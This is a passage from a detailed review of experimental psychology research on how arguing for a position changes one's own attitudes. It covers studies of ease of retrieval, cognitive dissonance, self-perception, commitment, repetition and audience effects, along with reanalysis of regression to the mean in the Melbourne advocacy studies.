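| Wrote two arguments | 86% | 90% |
| Wrote ten arguments | 44% | 33% |
| Read two arguments | | 30% |
| Read ten arguments | | 60% |
| Neither wrote nor read | 45% | 37% |

Readers were more willing to help after ten arguments than after two, but the reverse was true of writers. So having to produce ten arguments, rather than their number alone, seems to have removed the benefit of arguing. It did no further harm, because students who wrote ten were about as willing to help as those who wrote none.

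The evidence that difficulty was the reason is weaker. Students found ten arguments harder to write than two, and those who found the task easier were more likely to help. But when Müller and colleagues tested whether ease explained the difference between the two groups, they found no sign that it did. With only 60 writers, the test was too imprecise to rule out a substantial role for ease. Students also spent almost six minutes writing ten arguments and less than two minutes writing two, so some of those who wrote ten may have felt short of time when the woman asked for help. The gap between 90% and 33% is so large for groups of 30 that the true effect is probably smaller.

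Whether it is reasonable to lose confidence after struggling to think of arguments depends on who decided how many to look for. An employee who looks freely for reasons and finds few has grounds to become less sure. But if her manager asks for ten and she gets stuck at eight, she is struggling mostly because the manager asked for so many. She should still give eight good reasons more weight than two. People in these experiments who were asked for more arguments had no reason to expect the task to be as easy as it was for those asked for fewer, but they seem not to have allowed enough for this.

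Psychologists disagree about how reliable the effect of difficulty is. According to Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021), Weingarten and Hutchinson combined published and unpublished experiments and found a standardized effect of about 0.4, even after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. But when another team repeated twelve psychology experiments with a large, nationally representative American sample, only the assertiveness experiment failed to replicate. In *Ease of Retrieval in Evaluative Conditioning*, Ingendahl, Höhs and Pulm ran two preregistered experiments, with 392 people in all, on how much people like something they have seen paired with pleasant or unpleasant things. Making memories of the pairings easier or harder to retrieve had no direct effect on liking.

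Correcting for publication bias always involves some guesswork, so the large failed replication should carry considerable weight. However, that replication tested memories of one's own behaviour. People may know from years of experience how assertive they are, and so have little need to judge it by how hard it is to think of examples. They may rely more on that difficulty when judging a new policy. Clarkson, Tormala and Leone's third experiment therefore needs its own large replication before anyone can be sure that long thinking moderates people's views because it becomes difficult.

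### Does confidence cause extremity?

The 2011 experiments relied on mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. Suppose extra thinking time raises thought confidence by one point and, among people who had the same amount of time, each further point of confidence goes with an attitude 0.3 points more extreme. The estimated effect through confidence is then 1 × 0.3 = 0.3 points. If extra time made attitudes 0.5 points more extreme in total, the other 0.2 points would have come through other routes, such as added thoughts.

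When thinking times are assigned at random, an experimenter can be fairly sure that time caused the rise in confidence. Nobody assigned people to be confident, however, so the 0.3 is only a correlation. People who ended up with strong attitudes may have concluded from this that their thoughts must have been good, or some people may be both surer and more extreme than others about most things.

Double, Pinkus and colleagues (2026), in *Rating our certainty*, give a reason to expect such a correlation even when people haven't been persuading themselves. They asked people how much they liked various paintings, how much they agreed with general statements about life, and when the paintings were made. In all three cases, people were more confident about answers near the ends of the scale than near the middle.

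Double and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether asking people about their confidence changes their answers. In each of three experiments, about half of the 200 participants rated their confidence after every answer and the rest did not. Those who rated their confidence gave more extreme answers about how much they liked the paintings and how far they agreed with the statements, with standardized effects of nearly 0.3. Their estimates of the paintings' dates were less extreme by about the same amount. All three differences were only just statistically significant.

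The results still point to a risk in research on advocacy. If an experimenter asks only the advocates how confident they are, the question itself might make them look polarized. Asking everyone the same questions mostly solves this, and so does measuring attitudes before asking about confidence. It is harder to guess how such questions would affect views about a product release, which are partly preferences and partly predictions that could turn out wrong.

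Confidence might also affect what people mean by a number. Someone who answers +3 on a scale from "strongly against" to "strongly for" may mean that the release is an excellent idea, or that it is a fairly good idea and she is completely sure of it. Norris (2011), in *Real or Artifact?*, tested this by having people judge colours three, five or eight times. Repetition made them more confident. It also made their answers more extreme when they used numbers, but not when they picked a matching shade from a range of colours. The rise in confidence fully accounted for the more extreme numbers.

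Norris concluded that confidence affects how people use ambiguous scales, but also found some evidence that it changes the judgment itself. If thinking longer has the same effect on how people use attitude scales, some of the polarization in these experiments could reflect greater certainty rather than more extreme attitudes. Attitudes can't be matched to a colour chart, but an experimenter could ask a more definite question, such as how many weeks' delay an employee would accept in return for another round of safety tests. If she grew surer of her case but would still accept the same delay, her attitude would probably not have become more extreme.

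## Defending a position slightly stronger than one's own: Fazio, Zanna and Cooper's experiment

People often have to defend a stronger version of their own view. An employee who wants to release a product and monitor it closely may have to write that the remaining risks are small. She wouldn't have put it that way, but she doesn't think it is wrong. In *Dissonance and self-perception*, Fazio, Zanna and Cooper (1977) proposed that defending such a position can change her view without causing discomfort, as long as the position falls within her latitude of acceptance.

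### Finding the limits of what someone accepts

To find those limits, psychologists can give people a list of positions in order, from one extreme to the other. Each person marks the position closest to her own, any others she could accept, and those she objects to. The positions she leaves unmarked make up her latitude of noncommitment. The employee might answer like this:

| Position | Score | Her answer |
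|---|---|---|
| Release now, because there is no real risk | +3 | rejects |
| Release now, because the remaining risks are small | +2 | accepts |
| Release now and monitor closely | +1 | closest to her own |
| Release to a few customers, then decide | 0 | accepts |
| Wait a month for more tests | -1 | no view |
| Wait until outsiders have approved it | -2 | rejects |
| Never release it | -3 | rejects |

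Sherif, Kelly and colleagues used lists like this in *Personal Involvement, Social Judgment, and Action* to study how much an issue matters to people. They found that even people who took the same position differed in how involved they were. More involved people typically reject more of the positions on the list, so two employees could both choose +1 while only one of them finds +2 acceptable.

A latitude of acceptance usually includes positions both more and less extreme than a person's own. This employee could also defend a release to a few customers without objecting to what she was saying, and if her view moved toward that position, she would become more moderate. Fazio, Zanna and Cooper's theory concerns movement toward the position a person defends, so it predicts polarization only when that position is more extreme than her own.

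### Blaming the room

Fazio, Zanna and Cooper had some people write essays for a position in their latitude of acceptance and others for one in their latitude of rejection. Some writers had a lot of choice about whether to write, and others had little. Some of those with a lot of choice had a reason to blame any discomfort on the room.

This last step relies on a technique called misattribution. According to *On the Characteristics of the Cognitive Dissonance State*, Zanna and Cooper had earlier given people a placebo pill that supposedly put them in a bad mood. People who believed this did not then reduce the inconsistency between what they thought and what they had done. If discomfort causes attitude change, people who attribute their discomfort to a pill have less reason to change their attitudes, whereas the pill should make no difference if something else is the cause.

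The table shows whether writers with high choice changed their attitudes compared with writers who had low choice.

| Writers with high choice | Defended an acceptable position | Defended a rejected position |
|---|---|---|
| Had no reason to blame the room | changed | changed |
| Could blame the room | changed | did not change |

People who defended a position they rejected did not change their attitudes if they could blame the room for their discomfort, which suggests that discomfort caused the change in those who could not. People who defended an acceptable position changed their attitudes whether or not they could blame the room. Fazio, Zanna and Cooper concluded that dissonance explains the first kind of change and self-perception explains the second.

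"Discomfort" may be too specific a word for what the room cue affected. Other experimenters found that people also misattribute dissonance to pleasant things, such as cartoons and comedy routines. Because people seem unlikely to blame a cartoon for feeling bad, some theorists suggested that dissonance begins as neutral arousal, which people later label as pleasant or unpleasant. Fazio, Zanna and Cooper's argument still holds if this is right, because it requires only some kind of arousal that is present when people defend a rejected position and absent, or unimportant, when they defend an acceptable one.

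According to FORRT's *Cognitive Dissonance*, early researchers came to treat choice as necessary for dissonance and as a way to distinguish it from rival explanations. But in Fazio, Zanna and Cooper's experiment, choice also mattered for acceptable positions, where blaming discomfort on the room made no difference. So finding that people change their attitudes only when they feel free to choose is not enough to show that dissonance is responsible.

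### Inferring an attitude from what one has said

Daryl Bem, who proposed self-perception theory, argued that people partly learn what they think as an observer would, from what they do and the circumstances in which they do it. In one of his studies, people listened to a recording of a man enthusiastically describing a tedious task. Those who believed he was paid $1 for the description thought he had enjoyed the task more than those who believed he was paid $20. The $20 group could attribute his enthusiasm to the money. Bem suggested that people reason about themselves in the same way, especially when their feelings are weak or unclear.

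This would explain why choice matters for an acceptable position. If the employee freely wrote that the remaining risks are small, that is some evidence that she believes it, but it would be little evidence if her manager had insisted on the sentence.

A simple formula illustrates the process, although nobody has fitted it to these data:

new attitude = (1 - *w*) × earlier attitude + *w* × position defended,

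where *w* is the weight she gives to her own words as evidence of what she thinks. If she starts at +1, defends +2 and gives her words a weight of 0.3, she moves to +1.3. If her manager insisted on the words and the weight is only 0.05, she moves to +1.05.

On this account, someone who defends exactly her own position has no reason to become more extreme, because she learns only what she already thought, though she might become surer of it. Someone who repeatedly defends +2 may approach +2 but should not go past it. Attitude change through added thoughts (Tesser) or thought confidence (Clarkson, Tormala and Leone) has no such limit. An experimenter could therefore learn something about the mechanism by checking whether advocates ever become more extreme than the position they defended.

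An obvious objection to Bem is that the employee can remember what she thought an hour ago, so she doesn't need to infer her view from her essay. But in *Testing the Self-Perception Explanation of Dissonance Phenomena*, Bem and McConnell (1970) found that after people wrote essays against their own position, they tended to recall their earlier attitude as similar to their new one. An advocate whose view has shifted might therefore sincerely say that she has always held her new view. Poor memory cannot be the whole explanation, though, because when Ross and Shulman (1973) reminded people of their original answers, those who had argued against their own view still changed. That is a problem for self-perception as a general theory, but it fits Fazio, Zanna and Cooper's division, in which dissonance explains change after people defend something they reject.

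Kiesler, Nisbett and Zanna (1969), in *On Inferring One's Beliefs from One's Behavior*, offer more direct evidence about people arguing for their own side. They asked people to agree to stop passers-by and argue against air pollution. Each participant heard someone secretly working for the experimenters agree to do the same for a different cause. This person said either that he believed in his cause or that the research seemed worthwhile. Participants who heard him mention belief then opposed air pollution more strongly than those who heard him mention research.

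The experimenters measured these attitudes before the participants had argued with anyone, so the difference can't have come from repetition or from success at persuading people. Biased argument search doesn't easily explain it either, since both groups expected to argue for the same thing. Participants may still have copied the other person's apparent conviction, but the experiment suggests that merely agreeing to argue for a view can strengthen it when people take the agreement as a sign of what they believe.

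### How well the explanation holds up

The evidence for a second process depends on the finding that being able to blame the room mattered for rejected positions but not for acceptable ones. Establishing this requires comparing the two effects directly, because an effect can easily be significant in one half of an experiment and not in the other by chance. If the room cue has a standardized effect of 0.8 for rejected positions and none for acceptable ones, an experimenter would need about 25 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the first effect, but about 49 in each of four groups to have the same chance of detecting the difference between the two effects. Psychologists rarely ran experiments that large in the 1970s.

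Alternatively, dissonance may operate in both halves of the experiment but be weaker for acceptable positions, which are usually closer to the writer's own. The room cue partly answers this objection, since people should be able to misattribute slight discomfort as well as strong discomfort. But writers who feel only slight unease may not notice it or look for a cause, and then the cue would have no effect. Measuring arousal while people write for acceptable positions would be a better test than inferring its absence from their later attitudes.

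Even if dissonance plays no part, something other than self-perception could explain the effect of choice. Writers who feel free may put more effort into an essay, think of better arguments and trust them more. This would produce the effect through the mechanisms in the previous two sections, even if writers blamed the room for any discomfort. Experimenters could test this explanation by having independent readers rate the essays and asking writers how confident they were in their arguments. Kiesler, Nisbett and Zanna's result makes self-perception more plausible, but does not show that it occurred when people wrote the essays.

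In a 1979 comment, David Ronis and Anthony Greenwald questioned the idea that the two theories apply to different situations. Fazio, Zanna and Cooper replied the same year in *On the relationship of data to theory* that neither theory alone could explain both their own results and the rest of the literature, but the two together could. That is a limited achievement, since two theories can explain more results because one may fit where the other fails. A stronger reason to favour the combination is that it specifies in advance which theory should apply, using latitudes that people report before they write.

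The experiment is less informative about the latitude of noncommitment. Fazio, Zanna and Cooper defined attitude-congruent behaviour as defending any position in the latitude of acceptance, and attitude-discrepant behaviour as defending any in the latitude of rejection. The employee neither accepts nor rejects waiting a month for more tests, so defending that position fits neither definition. The boundary also depends on what counts as dissonance. Later theorists tied dissonance less to inconsistency and more to a threatened self-image or to responsibility for bad consequences. In those accounts, someone might feel dissonance after defending an acceptable position if she came to think her essay could do harm.

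The 39-laboratory replication by Vaidis and colleagues found no significant effect of choice, which is another reason for caution. It did not test acceptable positions, so it doesn't directly contradict the half of the 1977 experiment that matters most for proattitudinal advocacy. But both halves rely on choice, and a large study failed to find an effect of choice where psychologists had most expected one, which makes a small study's finding elsewhere less secure. It is plausible that people can shift toward an acceptable position without dissonance, but this needs a preregistered test with a few hundred people.

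### Holding a view more firmly without moving

Charles Kiesler, who worked on the air pollution experiment, also developed a theory of commitment, meaning how tightly a person is bound to something she has done. He thought acting in line with a view would mainly make the view harder to change, not necessarily more extreme. Payment should weaken commitment, because someone who speaks for a large fee can attribute the speech to the money.

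In *A Test of a Model for Commitment*, Kiesler and Sakumura (1966) offered people either $1 or $5, roughly $10 or $50 in today's money, to record a speech that agreed with their own opinion. The speakers later received a message attacking that opinion. Those paid $5 moved further toward the message's position than those paid $1.

Self-perception could also explain this, if the low-paid speakers concluded that they had spoken from conviction. But it would normally predict that they also became more favourable before anyone attacked their view. If they only became more resistant to attack, commitment is the better explanation, and a rating taken straight after the speech would have missed the effect. The experiment compared two levels of payment, so it doesn't show how the low-paid speakers would have compared with people who made no speech.

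In a later field study, *Commitment and the Boomerang Effect* (1971), Kiesler and colleagues asked women to sign a petition in favour of giving high school students information about birth control. Some of the signers then received a leaflet attacking that position. They were more willing to volunteer for the cause than women who had only signed or only received the leaflet. Criticism can therefore make someone who has already taken a public stand more willing to act on it, though willingness to volunteer is not quite the same as a more extreme attitude.

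Pallak and colleagues (1972), in *Effect of Commitment on Responsiveness to an Extreme Consonant Communication*, studied how people respond to a message that takes their side but goes further than they do. People who were more committed to their view moved more toward such a message.

Together with Kiesler's results, this suggests a way for committed people to polarize over time even if advocacy has no immediate effect on their attitudes. To use invented numbers, suppose that an uncommitted employee moves 0.2 points toward each message she hears. Five messages for the release and five against it would leave her where she started. If commitment raises the effect of supporting messages to 0.3 points and reduces that of opposing ones to 0.1, the same ten messages would move her a full point toward stronger support. This would be persuasion by other people, not self-persuasion, but a study that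 measured advocates' attitudes months apart could easily confuse the two.

The process might also repeat. Once the employee has moved from +1 to +2, she may find +3 acceptable and be willing to defend it. None of these experiments followed people through repeated rounds of advocacy, so they don't show whether this happens.

### Why weak attitudes should move more

If people infer their attitudes from their behaviour mainly when they are otherwise unsure of them, advocacy should have more effect on weak attitudes. A weak attitude here is one the person is unsure of, which is different from a moderate one. Two employees may both choose +1, one after months of weighing the evidence and the other because she has barely considered the matter. The second would have a larger *w* in the earlier formula, because her own words are a larger share of the information she has about her attitude.

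Holland, Verplanken and van Knippenberg (2002) tested the general idea in *On the Nature of Attitude-Behavior Relations*. They measured people's attitudes to the environmental group Greenpeace and how strongly they held them. A week later they gave the same people a chance to donate money to Greenpeace, then measured their attitudes again. Strong attitudes predicted who would donate, and donating had little effect on them. When people's initial attitudes were weak, they did not predict donations, but their later attitudes depended on whether they had donated.

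People chose whether to donate, so the second result has another possible explanation. Weak attitudes fluctuate more than strong ones. Someone who had come to like Greenpeace more during the week would be more likely to donate and also to give a favourable answer afterwards, even if donating did nothing to her attitude. Such shifts would be smaller among people with strong attitudes, which could produce the same difference between the groups.

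Chaiken and Baldwin (1981) avoided that problem by changing how people saw their past behaviour. They worded questions about environmental habits so that some people reported many green actions and others reported many harmful ones. The wording affected how strongly people then described themselves as environmentalists if their feelings and beliefs about the environment were less consistent with each other, but had little effect on people with more consistent attitudes.

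Chaiken and Yates later found the opposite for silent thought, which polarized people only when their feelings and beliefs agreed. Thinking seems to strengthen an attitude that is already clear, while self-perception has most influence on people without a clear attitude. An employee with a well-developed view of the release may therefore polarize more by thinking about it alone, and a colleague who has hardly thought about it may change more because of what she agreed to say.

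## Arguing to convince other people: Briñol, McCaslin and Petty's experiments

In *Self-Generated Persuasion*, Briñol, McCaslin and Petty (2012) found that whom people are trying to convince affects how much their own attitudes change, and that the direction of this effect depends on whether they already agree with what they are arguing. If people infer their attitudes from what they freely say, whom they are trying to convince should matter little.

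Some earlier researchers had studied self-persuasion by asking people for arguments that would convince somebody else, and others by asking people to try to convince themselves. Briñol and colleagues compared the two methods in four studies, using both positions people already favoured and positions they opposed. The table shows which aim changed people's attitudes more.

| Position argued for | Trying to convince oneself | Trying to convince someone else |
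|---|---|---|
| One they already favoured | smaller effect | larger effect |
| One they opposed | larger effect | smaller effect |

An audience therefore does not consistently strengthen or weaken self-persuasion. It made a difference in each of the two rows, but an experimenter who averaged them might conclude that it had no effect.

Briñol and colleagues attribute the pattern to effort. An employee who already supports a release needs little effort to convince herself, but she may expect an outsider to object and so try harder. A colleague who opposes the release may need more effort to convince himself than to convince an outsider, because he knows his own objections well and the outsider may have none.

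Abeywickrama describes the finding as depolarization among people who argued to themselves, but also points out that researchers in this area had compared attitudes only after advocacy, so the direction of change is unknown. If people who favour a policy start at an average of +1, for example, final averages of +1.6 after arguing to others and +1.2 after arguing to oneself would mean that both groups had polarized. Final averages of +1.1 and +0.7 would differ by the same amount, but would mean that the people who argued to themselves had become more moderate. Abeywickrama adds that the issues tended to be mild, such as university policies, and that attitudes on these may be easier to change than attitudes on questions people care about deeply.

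### From expected resistance to a changed attitude

In the proposed explanation, a person expects some resistance from whoever she is trying to convince, judges how much effort persuading them will take, and makes that effort. Her arguments then seem better to her, and her attitude moves further toward them.

The experimenters controlled the start of this chain by varying whom people were trying to convince. The evidence for the middle is weaker because it relies on people's own judgements of what they did. According to Abeywickrama, people arguing for their own side thought they had put less effort into convincing themselves than into convincing another person, and thought the resulting arguments were weaker. These judgements could be a result of a stronger attitude and not its cause. A more direct test would keep the audience the same and vary the effort, for example by telling some people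 that their reader is easy to convince and others that the same reader is stubborn.

The last step resembles the self-validation hypothesis, since thinking one's arguments are good is close to having confidence in one's thoughts. Extra effort could also improve the arguments themselves. An employee who works on a defence for an hour may find better reasons than one who spends ten minutes, and may then be right to become more favourable. But she is making a mistake if her reasons are no better and she values them more only because she spent an hour on them.

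Producing one's own arguments usually takes more effort than repeating someone else's, so the effects of effort and of producing the arguments oneself are easy to confuse. Miller and Wozniak (2001), in *Counter-Attitudinal Advocacy*, treated them as rival explanations for why people change after arguing against their own view. Briñol and colleagues' comparison largely avoids this problem because both groups produced their own arguments and differed only in whom they were trying to convince.

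The effort explanation is harder to reconcile with the finding that people who struggle to think of arguments sometimes become less persuaded. The explanation may concern how hard people try, while the finding concerns how difficult they find the task. Someone can try hard and find the work going well, or try hard and get stuck, and only getting stuck gives them a reason to doubt their side. Their effort ratings would be the same in both cases, so experimenters should also ask how difficult the task was.

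Evidence from counterattitudinal advocacy gives limited support to an explanation based on effort. Abeywickrama summarises a 2014 meta-analysis by Kim and colleagues of 230 studies, in which arguing against one's own view had an average effect equivalent to a standardized effect of about 0.47. The effect did not depend significantly on whether the task demanded extra effort, for example by requiring people to improvise or speak to an audience. However, those tasks may differ in other ways that hide an effect of effort.

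Tuller and colleagues tested a more specific audience in 2015. Participants moved toward an opposing view after briefly meeting someone who turned out to hold it, provided they expected that person to read their arguments, but not if they expected "an expert" to read them. The proposed reason, that people work harder on arguments when a qualified reader will scrutinise them, cannot be the whole explanation, because an expert should encourage hard work as well. People may also have wanted to understand, or get along with, someone they had met.

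Abeywickrama reports that Briñol and his coauthors found no difference between types of audience, such as friends and colleagues. This is compatible with the effort explanation if people expect about as much resistance from a friend as from a colleague. The Melbourne studies are a bigger problem for that explanation because they found no effect of the audience's opinion, and convincing opponents should take more effort than convincing supporters.

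### Arguing for a majority or a minority

In *Devil's Advocate or Advocate of Oneself*, Gordijn, Postmes and de Vries (2001) had people argue for a position that supposedly had either majority or minority support. In two studies, people who argued for their own view persuaded themselves more if it was the majority view, while those who argued for a view they did not hold persuaded themselves more if it was the minority view.

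People don't simply move toward whichever side is larger, because devil's advocates moved more toward a minority position than a majority one. The first result alone could be explained by people taking agreement as evidence. If most people support a policy, it is somewhat more likely to be a good one, and learning this could make a supporter more favourable even if she never argued for it. But the same information should also have moved devil's advocates toward a majority position.

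Gordijn and colleagues also found no difference in the number or nature of the arguments people produced, so it is unlikely that majority support worked by helping people think of more or better reasons. If effort had been responsible, it would probably have shown in the arguments, although people can try harder without producing anything visibly different.

Gordijn and colleagues' explanation is that people persuade themselves more when they see the group they are arguing for as similar to themselves. They had at first only measured similarity and found that it went along with self-persuasion, so they ran two more studies in which they manipulated it. Majority support led to more self-persuasion when people argued for a group they belonged to, while minority support did so when they argued for an outside group. Gordijn and colleagues attribute the second result to a small outside group being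 less threatening than a large one. Because they manipulated similarity, the evidence for it is in this respect stronger than the evidence for effort would be if it came only from people's ratings.

The number of people who share a view can therefore have opposite effects on people who make the same argument for it. Suppose 80% of an industry supports early releases. An employee who thinks of the industry as her own group may become more favourable to early releases when she defends them, while one who thinks of it as a powerful group of competitors may resist the view. However, the experiments again compared groups of advocates, so they don't show whether arguing for a minority's view makes supporters more moderate or only polarizes them less.

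### Repeating a view without arguing for it

People who try to convince others usually repeat themselves. In the first of three studies in *Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Extremity*, Downing, Judd and Brauer (1992) asked 150 students about 15 political issues, such as nuclear power and capital punishment. Each issue appeared zero, one, three or five times on an initial questionnaire. The repeated issues differed between students, so an issue's popularity could not explain the result.

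Half the students answered each question by choosing between two words, such as "good" and "bad", and the rest used a nine-point scale. Everyone then gave a final answer on a 29-point scale. Students who had chosen between words gave more extreme final answers on the issues they had been asked about more often. Those who had used the nine-point scale showed no such trend.

Choosing a word involves no argument, so this is evidence that repetition alone can make stated attitudes more extreme. Downing and colleagues think that students who had used the scale remembered roughly how strongly they had answered and stayed close to that answer. If so, an employee who repeatedly says "I'm for the release" may move further toward an extreme than one who repeatedly says "I'm about 70% for it". But the difference between the two formats was not statistically significant, so this prediction is tentative.

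Neutral students may also have had to pick a side and then stuck to it. To rule this out, Downing and colleagues had 61 other students say aloud, in their own words, how they felt about each issue. The students had nine seconds each time, and the instructions made clear that having no strong feeling was fine.

| Times they had spoken about the issue | Average distance from the middle (maximum 14) |
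|---|---|
| 0 | 7.98 |
| 1 | 7.78 |
| 3 | 8.20 |
| 5 | 9.08 |

Issues participants had spoken about five times ended up 1.1 points further from the middle than issues they had not spoken about. On the scale from -3 to +3, that would be about a quarter of a point. Speaking once had no visible effect, and most of the increase came between three and five statements.

The spoken statements tended to become more extreme and less elaborate with repetition, although neither trend quite reached significance. This suggests that someone may at first say she supports a policy except in certain cases, leave out the exceptions by the fifth time, and later rate her attitude to match the shorter statement. Downing and colleagues also considered whether attitudes seem stronger when they come to mind faster. Students responded faster to issues they had expressed a view on more often, but the data didn't show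 that speed caused the greater extremity rather than just accompanying it.

In a final experiment, Downing and colleagues looked for the same effect in judgements that had nothing to do with attitudes. They showed 55 students Chinese characters in shades from red through purple to blue, and had them name the colour each time. Later the students saw the characters in black and had to recall their colours. The students gave more extreme answers for characters they had seen eight times than for those they had seen three times. Downing and colleagues take this to illustrate how a practised response becomes more firmly attached to its object. Better memory could also explain the result, since a student who has forgotten whether a character was nearly red or nearly blue may answer "purple" as a compromise. People who say whether they support nuclear power have nothing comparable to forget, so this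 experiment is weaker evidence about attitudes than the other two.

### When the audience repeats the argument

In ordinary discussions, people who talk a lot about an issue also hear a lot about it. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) separated the two in *The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions*. They formed 35 groups of four students who were broadly on the same side of five political issues. In each one-minute meeting, two students took turns speaking for 30 seconds about an assigned issue while the other listened without replying. Each student had 15 meetings, scheduled so that how often she spoke about an issue was almost unrelated to how often she heard about it.

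For each extra time students spoke about an issue, their final attitude was 0.09 points further from the middle, again out of a possible 14. Speaking six times would add about half a point, or roughly a tenth of a point on the scale from -3 to +3. Hearing about an issue more often had no clear effect. Hearing about it from one more person added 0.21 points, though this estimate was not quite statistically significant.

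The effect of speaking varied greatly between groups. Brauer and colleagues transcribed discussions from 16 groups where the effect was especially large or small. It was larger where members reused one another's arguments (a correlation of 0.62), but how often people stated their position made no difference. The correlation would probably be lower across all 35 groups, because leaving out groups with middling effects exaggerates it, but it gave them a hypothesis to test.

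In Brauer and colleagues' second study, groups of three discussed six issues for 16 minutes. Two members had the task of bringing up particular issues often. The experimenters told the third either to reuse the others' arguments as much as possible or to avoid doing so. Everyone rated their attitudes on the same scale before and after the discussion. Across the 44 groups analysed, the average distance from the middle of the scale rose from 8.36 to 8.85.

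In groups where the third member reused arguments, attitudes became 0.44 points more extreme each time a person spoke about an issue. In groups where the third member avoided this, the increase was 0.14 points and could have been due to chance. The difference between the two kinds of group was significant only after Brauer and colleagues left out one group whose members had almost nothing to say about any issue. That is a sensible reason to leave a group out, but they made that decision after seeing the results. The third members told to avoid reusing arguments didn't fully succeed, which may have made the difference look smaller.

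When a speaker hears someone else repeat her argument, it could become more vivid to her, or she could feel responsible for it. Brauer and colleagues think she most likely takes the repetition as a sign that the argument is good. An employee who explains a release to sympathetic colleagues and hears them repeat her explanation may therefore grow more confident in it, even though they have added no evidence. Their agreement would give her some reason for confidence if they had checked the argument before adopting it. In the experiment, however, the third members repeated arguments because they had been instructed to, and the speakers didn't know this.

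Research on how speakers adapt to listeners also suggests that feedback matters. When people describe someone to a listener who likes or dislikes that person, their own opinion often shifts toward the listener's. According to Abeywickrama, this happened with an audience of three only if the speakers learned that the audience had correctly identified the person. These speakers were trying to be understood, not to persuade, so this is only indirect support.

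### Longer roles and audiences that answer back

Effort and repetition lead to different predictions about someone who defends the same position for months. A company spokesperson has to work hard on her first statement about a release, but by the tenth she can reuse old sentences. If effort causes self-persuasion, the tenth statement should change her attitude less than the first. If repetition causes it, her attitude may keep changing, particularly when colleagues repeat her phrases. The students in Downing's oral study gave shorter and less elaborate answers as their attitudes became more extreme, so increasing effort does not seem necessary for polarization. But the study lasted only one session, and Downing and colleagues suspected that the effect would fade. An experimenter would need to follow new spokespeople for months to find out whether it fades between statements or builds up.

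Real stakes could change the result in either direction. A person whose job or reputation depends on defending a view well has more reason to work on her arguments, which should increase self-persuasion according to the effort account. But she also has an obvious external reason for what she says, which should reduce self-persuasion according to the self-perception account. The students in the repetition studies had very little to lose whatever they said.

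To show whether advocacy polarizes people at all, Briñol and colleagues' comparison would also need a control group that does not argue. If it also included measurements before and after the arguing, it could show whether people who try to convince themselves of something they already believe become less sure when they find little new to say.

Brauer and colleagues' students mostly spoke to people who agreed with them, and in the paired meetings the listener could not reply. A critic who finds a flaw in an argument could make the advocate trust it less, or make her work harder to find a better one. But much of the change may happen before anyone replies, because the competitive debaters in *Self-Persuasion* (2019) shifted toward their randomly assigned side before they faced a live opponent.

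## When advocates became less extreme: the Melbourne studies

In seven studies completed in 2020, Abeywickrama measured people's attitudes before and after they argued for their own side, to show which way their attitudes moved. These are the most direct tests so far of how arguing for a view affects someone who already holds it. Abeywickrama reports 1,946 participants in total, but the samples listed for the separate studies add up to 1,883. In the first two studies, advocates became less extreme on average.

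In the first study, 321 psychology students read about a law that might stop Australian households from setting their thermostats above 20 degrees Celsius in winter. They rated how much they agreed with it and how certain they were, then wrote arguments to convince someone who disagreed with them. Afterward, they listed the thoughts they had while writing and rated their agreement and certainty again.

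Of these students, 155 supported the law, 121 opposed it and 45 were neutral. The 276 supporters and opponents moved an average of 0.33 points toward neutral, a standardized effect of 0.26. Both groups moved by about the same amount.

In the second study, 495 students who were not neutral about the law wrote arguments for a reader who agreed with them, disagreed with them or had no view. They moved toward neutral by an average of 0.31 points on the seven-point scale, and the reader's opinion made no detectable difference. This time opponents moved further toward neutral (0.46 points) than supporters (0.19). One reason may be that the average attitude to the law became slightly more favourable, rising from 4.25 to 4.36, and a shift in that direction takes opponents toward neutral and supporters away from it.

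The averages also don't show how many people did not soften. According to Abeywickrama, between 30% and 35% of participants in the studies that used students became less extreme, so most kept the same attitude or became more extreme.

### Less extreme but more certain

While attitudes moved toward neutral, average certainty rose. It also rose in the two later studies that measured it, where attitudes did not become less extreme. All certainty ratings used 9-point scales.

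| Study | People | Average polarization score | Certainty before | Certainty after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First heating study | 276 (321 for certainty) | -0.33 | 6.39 | 6.71 |
| Second heating study | 495 | -0.31 | 5.38 | 6.37 |
| First study of attack and defence | 125 | no depolarization | 7.22 | 7.92 |
| Second study of attack and defence | 178 | no depolarization | 7.09 | 7.64 |

Abeywickrama doesn't test whether these average rises are larger than chance would produce, but the reported standard deviations allow a rough check. Even if we assume, pessimistically, that students' first and second certainty ratings are uncorrelated, the rise of 0.32 points in the first study is about 2.5 times its standard error (the typical size of a chance error in an average). The other three rises are between 2.8 and 9 times theirs. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation. Regression to the mean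 is also unlikely, since nobody selected these people for being unsure.

The size of the rise in certainty is harder to determine. Students in the second study started a full point less certain than those in the first, although they answered the same questions about the same law, but ended only a third of a point less certain. The second study's larger rise therefore comes from its low starting point, which nothing in the design obviously explains.

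It is also unclear whether arguing caused the rise, because all the participants argued. The law was hypothetical, and many students had probably never considered it. Spending a few minutes on a new proposal might make people surer of their view whether they argue about it, read about it or think about it silently.

The averages also don't show whether the same people became both more moderate and more certain. An employee who strongly supports a release might write a defence of it, notice exceptions she would want, and end up as a moderate supporter who is very sure of her position. Alternatively, a third of employees might soften and become less sure while the rest keep their attitudes and become surer, in which case no one becomes both more moderate and more certain. Either pattern could produce the averages in the table.

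### How much regression to the mean could explain

Regression to the mean should lower the average polarization score even if arguing has no effect. In the first two studies, the average attitude was close to neutral, and students who were not neutral started about two points away from it. Suppose that the correlation between first and second answers would have been 0.85 if nobody had argued. The expected fall is then

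2 × (1 - 0.85) = 0.3 points.

The observed falls were 0.33 and 0.31, so on this assumption arguing did almost nothing to extremity.

However, the conclusion depends heavily on the retest correlation, which nobody measured. The table shows what different values would imply for the first study.

| Retest correlation without arguing | Expected score from regression alone | Remaining effect of arguing |
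|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | -0.50 | +0.17 (polarization) |
| 0.80 | -0.40 | +0.07 |
| 0.85 | -0.30 | -0.03 |
| 0.90 | -0.20 | -0.13 |
| 0.95 | -0.10 | -0.23 (depolarization) |

The reported standard deviations imply a correlation of roughly 0.75 to 0.8 between students' first and second answers. If arguing had no effect, the correlation would have been the same without it, and regression to the mean would explain the whole fall in extremity. But arguing could have lowered the correlation by making some students less extreme and others more extreme. Without arguing, the correlation might have been above 0.9, since students answered the same question twice in one sitting and could remember their first answer.

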